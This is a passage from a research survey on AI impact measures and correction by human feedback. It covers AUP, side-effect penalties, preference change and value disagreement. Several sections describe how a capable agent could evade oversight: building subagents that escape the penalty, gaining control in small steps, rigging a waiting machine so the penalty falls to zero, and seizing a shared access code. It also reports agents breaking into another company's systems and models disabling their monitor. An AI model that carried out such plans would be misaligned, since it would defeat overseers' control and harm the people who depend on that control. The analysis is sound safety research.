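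A person can reject a dirty rug without knowing how much clean rugs matter compared with everything else, so this kind of feedback requires much less knowledge than ranking all attributes. But someone still has to choose the slack and the size of the penalty, and these choices set a rough exchange rate between the attributes.

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) lets the robot choose both which situations to ask about and what kind of feedback to request. The robot groups similar situations and asks more often about groups where earlier answers showed that its predictions were wrong. It chooses the kind of feedback based on how much it expects to learn, how much effort answering takes and how likely the person is to answer. In four simulated tasks, this method avoided side effects at least as well as the alternatives.

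The caution raised the cost of finishing the task by 16% when pushing a box, 36% in outdoor navigation and 75% in a room full of vases, compared with a robot that ignored side effects. In the vase room, the cost rose by only 51% for a robot that knew every penalty in advance. Anand and Saisubramanian describe the effect on the task as not substantial, but that description fits the box-pushing result better than the vase result.

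These simulations assumed that feedback is immediate and accurate. In the journal version, *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues (2026) added a pilot study with 12 people in a simulated grid and a study in which 30 people gave feedback to a robot arm. They report that the method was practical with real users and sped up learning.

Other recent work tries to learn more from each answer. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) trains reward models on six kinds of simulated feedback and combines them. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* selects the environments and feedback that reveal most about the intended reward.

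In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) look for mistakes in human feedback by estimating how much each judgement affects a reward model's performance. They use these estimates to detect common biases among labellers and to help labellers bring their judgements closer to those of experts.

### Attributes nobody has thought of

Under all of these methods, the agent cannot ask about anything missing from its description of the world. Zhang and colleagues' agent knows every feature and is uncertain only about the permissions. To test an agent without full knowledge of the features, Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the floor type from the box-pushing robot's state. The robot could then no longer represent why pushing a box was sometimes acceptable and sometimes not, and it became worse at avoiding side effects.

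Another suggested remedy for such cases is for a person to change the agent's surroundings instead of its objective. After watching some sample runs, the person might move a table or take away a rug. The agent doesn't have to learn anything about rugs, but somebody has to notice the damage first.

The impact limit helps more when nobody has thought of the attribute. Suppose nobody realises that community well-being matters, so no proxy includes it. An exact limit keeps it at 7 while the human balances the other three attributes, and U reaches 19.4, compared with 17.3 when the agent optimises the same three without a limit.

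The limit protects an unknown attribute but can't improve it. If engagement were the overlooked attribute, it would stay at 1 and U would stop at 18.2. In both cases, the human can get by without knowing about the attribute only because the agent holds it fixed anyway.

### Harms that appear late

The convergence proof assumes that the human sees the full consequences of one proxy before sending the next. Saisubramanian and colleagues make a similar assumption about their learned penalty, which covers only harm that people notice immediately after an action.

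Suppose the factory robot wears down the floor a little on every trip, and the floor cracks after a thousand trips. No single trip deserves rejection, and penalizing the last one would teach the robot the wrong lesson. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method can handle a penalty for a sequence of actions only if that penalty can be split into separate penalties for each action.

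In the recommender, people might discover the harm from lower diversity only months later. Until then, they would undervalue diversity, and each revision would look like an improvement. Waiting longer between revisions would let people notice more of these harms, but would also delay every correction.

### Preferences that change

Changing preferences are partly a reason to keep revising the objective. Suppose users come to value diversity twice as much after the recommender has reached (5, 5, 5, 5). That state is worth 25 by their new values, and the best possible state is worth 26.5. A human who keeps revising the objective can move the recommender towards the better state, whereas an agent given a complete objective at the start would stay at (5, 5, 5, 5).

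It is harder to say what counts as an improvement when the agent has changed what users value. Suppose the recommender has reached (5, 1, 5, 7), and users who now see less variety come to value it half as much. The human updates the proxy, and the agent moves revenue and diversity from 5 each to 6.32 and 3.16. Together they are now worth more by the users' new values (7.9, up from 7.5) but less by their old ones (9.5, down from 10). The agent followed every instruction, and the model gives no basis for choosing between the old and new values because it contains only one fixed U.

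Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that following people's intentions is not enough for safety, because AI systems can reshape those intentions. In their simulations, an AI drastically changed people's values even when its influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than other influences. They propose a fixed limit on such influence and a separate objective of preserving people's long-term ability to control their lives. The simulations show that small influences can accumulate, but they are too simple to show how fast this happens among real users.

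### People who disagree

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model one human and leave combining several people's preferences to future work. Disagreement causes trouble when it is about the exchange rate between attributes. For example, the first proxy might cover revenue and diversity, with advertisers valuing revenue three times as much as diversity and users the reverse.

| Revenue and diversity | Value to advertisers | Value to users |
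|---|---|---|
| (1, 7), the start | 10 | 22 |
| (2.24, 6.71), the users' choice | 13.4 | 22.4 |
| (5, 5), equal weights | 20 | 20 |
| (6.71, 2.24), the advertisers' choice | 22.4 | 13.4 |

Both groups want revenue to rise from 1 to 2.24. Beyond that point they disagree, and once revenue passes 3.4, users are worse off than at the start. If the two groups take turns writing the proxy, the agent moves back and forth forever, and each group averages 17.9. Both would do better with a permanent compromise at (5, 5), though users would do even better if the system had never run.

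The convergence result therefore applies only after the group has settled on a single U. Min and colleagues suggest bringing labellers closer to experts, which is reasonable when the labellers have made mistakes, but it settles the dispute in the experts' favour when labellers and experts want different things.

### Values that resist a single number

Another reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper objected that even one person may have no exchange rate to give if some outcomes can't be compared. That person could still approve changes that improve one attribute and harm none. But once all resources are in use, as they are at (1, 1, 7, 7), improving one attribute always harms another, so the process can't start.

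Saisubramanian and colleagues partly avoid this problem by keeping the task and its side effects as separate objectives, since minutes of work and the cost of cleaning a rug have different units. The agent puts the task first but can give up a set amount of expected task reward, called the slack, to reduce harm. It will use all of the slack even if that achieves little. In their example, an agent with a slack of 25% of its expected task reward has an expected penalty of 3, less than that of a single mild side effect in their experiments. With a slack of 50%, it would give up another quarter of its task reward to remove that penalty. They concede that many people would not want this trade, but the agent can't know that unless someone tells it how many minutes a clean rug is worth.

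## How a capable agent could satisfy the penalty and still do harm

Most of the failures so far come from agents that predict badly or people who lack information. Better prediction removes some of these failures, but it also helps an agent find plans that do damage while keeping the penalty low. Researchers have studied such plans mostly through thought experiments and tiny gridworlds. Their work shows which effects a penalty formula leaves out, but gives little evidence of how often a real system would exploit the gap.

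### Building another agent

AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve, but not what something it builds could achieve. *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (Armstrong, 2020) shows the consequence in a gridworld. A robot earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain devices that permanently give a robot the ability to teleport anywhere, this world's equivalent of becoming very powerful. The only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, which a robot can do only by teleporting.

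The robot starts two moves from the nearest device. Moving closer would raise its ability to reach the red button, and moving away would lower it. A strong penalty works in this case, because it makes the robot zigzag down the corridor and stay exactly two moves from a device all the way.

Armstrong then adds spare parts to the example. The robot uses them to build a second robot, a *subagent*, without changing its own distance from a device, so the penalty stays at 0. The first robot then does nothing for the rest of the episode. The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing, so the penalty remains 0 whatever the subagent does. The subagent walks into an alcove and teleports to the blue button.

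A second post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020), tries other baselines. In one example, the penalty counts any gain in the robot's ability to reach a red button eight steps away, compared with a world where it never acted. The short way to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the robot must take a 28-step loop. A subagent can go the short way in 9 steps. With γ = 0.9, the loop is worth 0.05, while building a subagent in five steps and then sending it is worth 0.23. The penalty stays at 0 as the subagent passes the red button, because the formula measures how quickly the robot itself could get there, which would still take eight steps.

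This works only if the robot gives up some control. If the subagent obeyed a shouted order to turn towards the red button, the robot could have the button pressed almost at once, and the formula would count that as a gain. The penalty therefore favours subagents that the robot can't fully command, and people may not be able to command them either.

Armstrong's results depend on what the penalty counts and on the baseline:

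| What the penalty counts | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the world itself | Evaded | Holds |
| Losses in the agent's abilities, as in relative reachability | Evaded | Holds |
| Gains in the agent's abilities | Evaded | Mostly evaded |

The stepwise baseline did best in the early gridworlds because it prevents offsetting, but it is the easiest to evade with a subagent. Turner and colleagues' full version of AUP also uses inaction rollouts. According to Armstrong's analysis, these rollouts make AUP behave like the inaction baseline once the subagent exists. The agent is then still penalized for losses, but it can mostly avoid the penalty on gains, which was supposed to keep it from becoming powerful.

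A single robot can also cause this problem. Because the penalty depends on what the agent could do later, the agent can lower it by restricting its own later actions. If the robot in the second example could lock its steering, it could drive straight past the red button without ever becoming more able to reach it.

An obvious fix is to count the subagent's abilities too, but designers would then have to define what a subagent is. To show why this is hard, Armstrong imagines a boulder rolling past the red button. Nobody would ask what the boulder could have achieved if it had decided to turn, yet a simple machine programmed to go straight can't turn either.

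One commenter on the second post concluded that a robust measure would need specific facts about its environment, much as people use many details to decide who is responsible when a child breaks a vase. Turner disagreed, arguing that simple measures had already scaled to complex environments and that responsibility was a distraction. But the SafeLife agents behind the scaling claim were far too limited to design another agent. In reply to the first post, Turner called the problem the "primary remaining open challenge" in impact measurement.

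Once the subagent is running, human revision comes too late. A new objective reaches only the first robot, and switching that robot off achieves nothing because it is already idle. People would have to step in while the subagent is being built, before any harm has occurred and while the penalty is still 0. Soares and colleagues' requirement that a corrigible agent create only corrigible agents addresses this directly, but the impact penalty doesn't provide that safeguard.

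### Small steps towards a large change

An agent can also gain power in steps so small that each gets almost no penalty under the stepwise baseline. Suppose it could take control of the whole factory in 100 steps, and the auxiliary function gives 1 for every step in control. With γ = 0.996, being in control is worth 250. At each step of the plan, doing nothing would only delay the takeover by one step, so PENALTY ÷ SCALE is (1 − γ)/γ, or 0.004. The discounted total over all 100 steps is about 0.33, which is less than the penalty of about 0.5 that the robot gets in one step for wrecking a single machine, with the same γ and the two auxiliary functions used earlier.

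The total penalty is low because the agent's attainable value already included what it could gain by taking over. An agent that could seize control has almost the same attainable value as one that has already done so. Turner noted a similar effect with confinement, where locking a superintelligent agent in a box would barely lower its attainable value if it could expect to get out.

Armstrong built on an idea from forum commenter Ofer to reduce the penalty from 0.004 per step to exactly 0. The agent builds a machine that will carry out the rest of the plan. If the agent finishes on schedule, the machine waits one step before starting. If the agent finishes one step late, the machine starts immediately. At every point during construction, working for a step and resting for a step therefore lead to the same starting time, so the agent's attainable value is the same either way.

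The inaction baseline would catch the simple version of the takeover. If the agent had never acted, control would still be 100 steps away and its attainable value would be 167. Once the agent took control, its attainable value would be about 50% higher than that at every later step. But this baseline brings back offsetting, and the agent could still use a subagent.

Over a hundred steps, people have many chances to intervene, and in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's protocol the human reviews everything that has happened since the start. The human still has to decide what to object to, which is difficult. If the agent only acquires passwords, spare parts and permissions, true utility may not fall until the agent has control, and at every review until then, people would find the world as good as before or better. To intervene in time, they would have to treat the growth in the agent's abilities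 as a warning in itself, and measure that growth from the first day instead of from the last revision.

### Whether catastrophe requires power

Turner's most general reply is that a penalty doesn't have to block every harmful plan, because catastrophes have a common cause. Turner defines a catastrophe as an event that destroys people's ability to get what they want. Some catastrophes do this to almost everyone. A large asteroid strike, for example, would make it harder for people, AI systems and trout to achieve nearly anything. The *catastrophic convergence conjecture* is that badly aligned goals tend to lead to catastrophe because pursuing them as well as possible involves gaining power.

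The conjecture rests on two claims. The first is that people can achieve much of what they value if they still control their future. The second is that an agent usually has a reason to take that control only if it needs more power for its own goal. If both are true, penalising gains in power could prevent catastrophe without any information about human values.

Some evidence supports the second claim. Turner proved in his thesis that for most reward functions the best policy avoids being switched off. The Hugging Face break-in fits the pattern on a much smaller scale, since the agents gained access to another company's systems while looking for solutions to their test tasks.

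The step from the conjecture to the remedy is less secure. A commenter compared the conjecture to saying that people teleported to the Moon tend to die because they lack oxygen. That is true, but if they had oxygen, something else would kill them. Turner has replied to such doubts with a stronger claim, that if the best policy for a goal is catastrophic, power-seeking is the cause, unless the goal values harm for its own sake.

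Krakovna was not convinced that a catastrophe requires someone to take over the world, since pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change could all do enormous damage without that. She imagined an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory and accidentally lets one escape. If the pandemic doesn't help the AI design more viruses, a penalty on its power to design them would count reading a biology textbook as impact but not the pandemic.

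Turner had already allowed for accidents, such as an AI that mismanages a power grid and triggers a nuclear war. The conjecture doesn't cover them, because it concerns what makes a policy optimal, and an accident doesn't make a policy optimal. Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter, liked this narrower scope because he thought research should first aim to prevent AI from causing catastrophe on purpose. That aim is reasonable, but an impact penalty was originally meant to prevent accidents too.

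Some harms in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model involve neither an accident nor a gain in power. The content recommender can reach a proxy score of 14.14 from any state, so its ability to pursue the proxy doesn't grow as it cuts diversity and well-being to 0. In the example where true utility falls to −22,026, the agent also uses only abilities it had at the start, so a penalty on power gains would stay at 0 in both examples.

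In the recommender example, people can recover by revising the proxy, because every change in the model is reversible and the agent accepts the new proxy. This fits Turner's first claim, that people who keep control can usually repair what went wrong. But after the virus was released, people could not undo the release by giving the AI a new objective, even though they would still have all their formal control over it.

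### Turner's redesign of the penalty

In February 2020, Turner used the conjecture to redesign AUP for very capable agents. He started from a loophole in fixed auxiliary goals. Suppose the auxiliary goal is for the agent to survive. The agent could build a monitor that would restrict it if it tried to maximise its survival. Its measured ability to survive would then stay constant while its power to do everything else grew.

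Turner's solution was to make the agent's own task reward the auxiliary goal. An agent seeks power in order to earn more of that reward, and it can't fake a low ability to earn the reward without giving up the ability itself. With V as the value of a state under the task reward, the new penalty is

λ × max(V after the action − V after doing nothing, 0) ÷ (V now − Q-value of doing nothing)

The formula differs from the original in three other ways:

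- It compares the values of the next states and leaves out the reward for the current step. Otherwise, completing the task would itself count as a gain in ability.
- It penalises only gains, because a cautious agent often has to accept a lower attainable reward.
- It divides by what the agent would lose by idling for one step. In the original formula, the divisor grows as the agent becomes more powerful, which shrinks the penalty.

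Turner tested this in only one environment, the Correction gridworld, where the agent can reach its goal only by disabling its off-switch. A simple version of the original AUP, without rollouts, disabled the switch at any λ up to 1. The new version disabled it only at λ up to 0.125.

The robot in the factory hall illustrates a drawback of the redesign. With γ = 0.9, a step adds a penalty of 1.11λ if it brings the robot closer to delivery than standing still would. The straight route through the machine has one such step before the delivery, and the detour has two, since its first step brings the robot no closer.

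| λ | Straight, wrecking the machine | Detour | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.67 | 0.16 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.21 | −1.17 | 0 |

No value of λ makes the robot take the detour. It drives through the machine when λ is below about 0.81 and stands still when λ is higher. Under the original AUP, it takes the detour at any λ between about 0.34 and 4.7.

Krakovna objected that the new penalty could not prevent side effects even in principle. She expected the agent to either do nothing or simply maximise its reward, depending on λ. She proposed a test in which an agent can put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. At some λ, the penalty should make the agent put the strawberry on the plate without taking over the world, instead of switching straight from taking over the world to doing nothing.

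Shah doubted that the underlying idea, pursuing a goal without becoming more able to pursue it, had a clear meaning. Turner compared it to telling a factory manager to make many paperclips without increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make workers stay longer or switch to steel with fewer defects, and was unsure which of these counted as increasing capacity. Turner left the questions for later work.

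Turner agreed that the new penalty would do badly in SafeLife, but had designed it for superintelligent systems, for which power-seeking might be the main danger. A smart enough agent would realise that people disapprove of broken vases and might switch it off, so it would spare the vases as long as people had power over it. This approach relies on human correction to prevent ordinary side effects, and on the penalty to keep correction possible. That is sensible for damage that people notice and can link to the agent, but it doesn't help if nobody notices the damage or if the agent expects to finish its task before anyone reacts.

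The redesign also left the subagent problem unsolved. The penalty is still 0 whenever the agent does nothing, so an agent that has built a suitable subagent can avoid all later penalties by staying idle. Armstrong's waiting machine also works. Turner basically agreed with Armstrong that the underlying problem is the agent's ability to restrict its own future actions. Turner expected this to be fixable, as many earlier objections to AUP had been, but accepted that the problem had remained after every other improvement, which was some evidence that it was harder to fix.

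Turner's safety argument for the redesign requires the formula to penalise catastrophic gains in power much more than the most impactful plan that people would want, for instance ten times as much. Lowering λ slowly would then lead to a useful plan well before a catastrophe became worthwhile to the agent. A plan that evades the formula breaks this condition whatever the value of λ.

### Whose abilities the penalty protects

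AUP relies on the assumption that limiting changes in the agent's abilities also protects people's abilities. Shah questioned this because people are harmed when they become less able to pursue their own goals, but the penalty measures how well the agent could pursue goals. Keeping the agent weak could still protect people, since a weak agent can't take much from anyone. However, Shah didn't believe the penalty would keep the agent that weak unless it was so strong that the agent did nothing.

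AUP penalizes the absolute change in the agent's abilities, so it covers two important cases. The agent's abilities fall along with people's if it wrecks something that everyone needs, and they rise if it seizes resources from people. The penalty misses cases where people lose something and the agent's abilities stay the same.

Suppose the factory robot and a technician share a forklift. The robot changes the access code so that only it can drive. It could already use the forklift at any time, so its attainable values barely change, but the technician can no longer move anything heavy.

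Turner's reply applies to some environments. In SafeLife, people can affect the grid only through the agent, so preserving its abilities preserves theirs. The factory is different because the technician acts directly.

A penalty could instead measure changes in people's abilities. Shah pointed out that penalising every change in what people can achieve would keep an AI from ever helping them. Penalising only their losses avoids this, but the agent then needs a model of who the people are and what they can do. AUP was attractive partly because it needs no such model.

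People would soon discover the forklift problem and could tell the robot to restore the old code. They could not do this if the robot had changed the code to the control room, where they revise its objective. Revision is therefore a good remedy for lost abilities other than the ability to revise, so designers have a strong reason to protect that ability explicitly.

### Independent of values, safe and useful

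Some of these disputes come from a general difficulty Shah described in 2018. He argued that no impact measure can simultaneously be independent of human values, rule out every catastrophic plan, and let the AI do useful work. He believed this but had no proof, and he wanted anyone proposing a measure to explain why the difficulty didn't apply to it.

An impact measure can easily achieve two of three goals: working without knowledge of human values, preventing catastrophes, and leaving the agent useful. If task utility can't exceed 1, a penalty of 1.01 on everything except the no-op achieves the first two by preventing every catastrophe the agent could actively cause, but the agent never does anything. Lowering the penalty enough to make the agent useful also lets it carry out dangerous plans. To allow useful plans and block dangerous ones, the measure has to distinguish between them, but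 some useful and dangerous plans may cause equally large physical changes and differ mainly in what people think of them.

Krakovna largely agreed in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. She thought it was "probably not possible" to construct a measure that is both useful and independent of values. She mentioned Armstrong's example of a bucket of water, where the agent has to know something about people's preferences for the bucket. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans reached much the same conclusion by considering chaotic environments.

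Turner warned against declaring the problem impossible, because some similar claims about impact measures had proved wrong. He also argued that AUP receives information about values indirectly. An agent that expects people to switch it off after a bad action expects to lose its attainable value, so the penalty discourages the action. Shah welcomed this but thought it covered only part of the problem. If an asteroid were about to hit Earth, an AUP agent might know that people wanted the asteroid stopped and still be unable to justify the impact of stopping it. Shah added that the more a measure relies on approval, the less independent of values it becomes.

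Another answer is to drop the first property, since a measure is still worth having if it requires much less information about values than a full objective would. Shah and colleagues proposed one readily available source of this information, the state of the world before the agent acts. If a room is full of intact vases, someone has probably taken care not to break them.

Neither of two recent designs disproves Shah's claim. CCO depends on values and does not protect completely, while Nayebi's strict priority for low impact makes the agent much less useful.

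Revision makes the second property easier to satisfy. If people can correct ordinary mistakes, the measure only has to rule out harm they can't undo and actions that would stop them from making corrections. Designers still need some knowledge of values to decide what to rule out, but much less than they would need to rank every outcome.

### Competing with agents that have no penalty

Even a measure that worked would put its users at a disadvantage. Turner acknowledged that impact measures make agents much less useful and that competition would push developers to weaken them. In the software test of CCO, for example, the agent with a 10% limit on vulnerable patches solved only about half as many issues as it would have by always choosing the thorough patch.

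One commenter said that an AI asked to invent a better solar cell would start by reading about materials science, which would increase its abilities. Turner answered that the penalty is a trade-off rather than a ban, so the agent would accept modest gains in ability but avoid plans that gained more power than the task needed. Another commenter said that a successful solar cell would make its owner richer at competitors' expense, and worried that owners would prefer AI without the penalty if it discouraged this. Turner replied that an ideal version of AUP doesn't directly penalise power gained by the user.

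Turner expected AUP agents to remain competitive on limited tasks such as construction work or answering questions, but not on many others. They clearly could not stop other people's dangerous AI, because doing so would require a great deal of power. AUP restricts both well-meaning and harmful agents, so a developer who uses it gains no protection from a rival who doesn't.

Revision offers little help here because people can correct their own agent but not a rival's. They can also revise the penalty weight λ, and a company that is losing customers to a less cautious competitor has a reason to lower it. People may then use the process for correcting the objective to gradually remove the impact limit, through reductions that each look reasonable at the time.

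### Whether real systems are maximisers

Almost every argument in this debate treats the AI as an agent that maximises a fixed function. Shah doubted that this was a good model of the AI systems people would build by default. He conceded that his earlier writing didn't support this doubt very well and that he needed to argue for it more fully.

Turner later came to think that reward shapes a network during training but doesn't specify its goal. If he is right, subtracting an impact penalty from the reward might not produce a system that aims to limit its impact.

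Armstrong's agent builds subagents because that is the best policy under the formula. A system that doesn't search for the best policy may never find this one, which weakens the objection to the penalty. But the case for the penalty is also weaker, because it assumes that the agent responds to the formula, which training may not ensure.

Real systems can get around restrictions without being perfect maximisers. The language models in Hudson's coding experiment usually disabled their monitor when the prompt gave them an ordinary objective. Methods that check actions from outside the system depend less on its actual objective. CCO, for example, scores each proposed action regardless of the system's reason for proposing it, but its overseers still have to recognise when a harmless-looking script will start another agent later.

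Shah preferred that alignment research aim for an AI that reliably carries out a fuzzy but fairly well-specified task as people intended, even at a level beyond human ability. People would give such an AI one task at a time, rather than control over the future, and decide on the next task after seeing the result. They could revise their objectives between tasks, but that would not help if the AI made an irreversible mistake during one.
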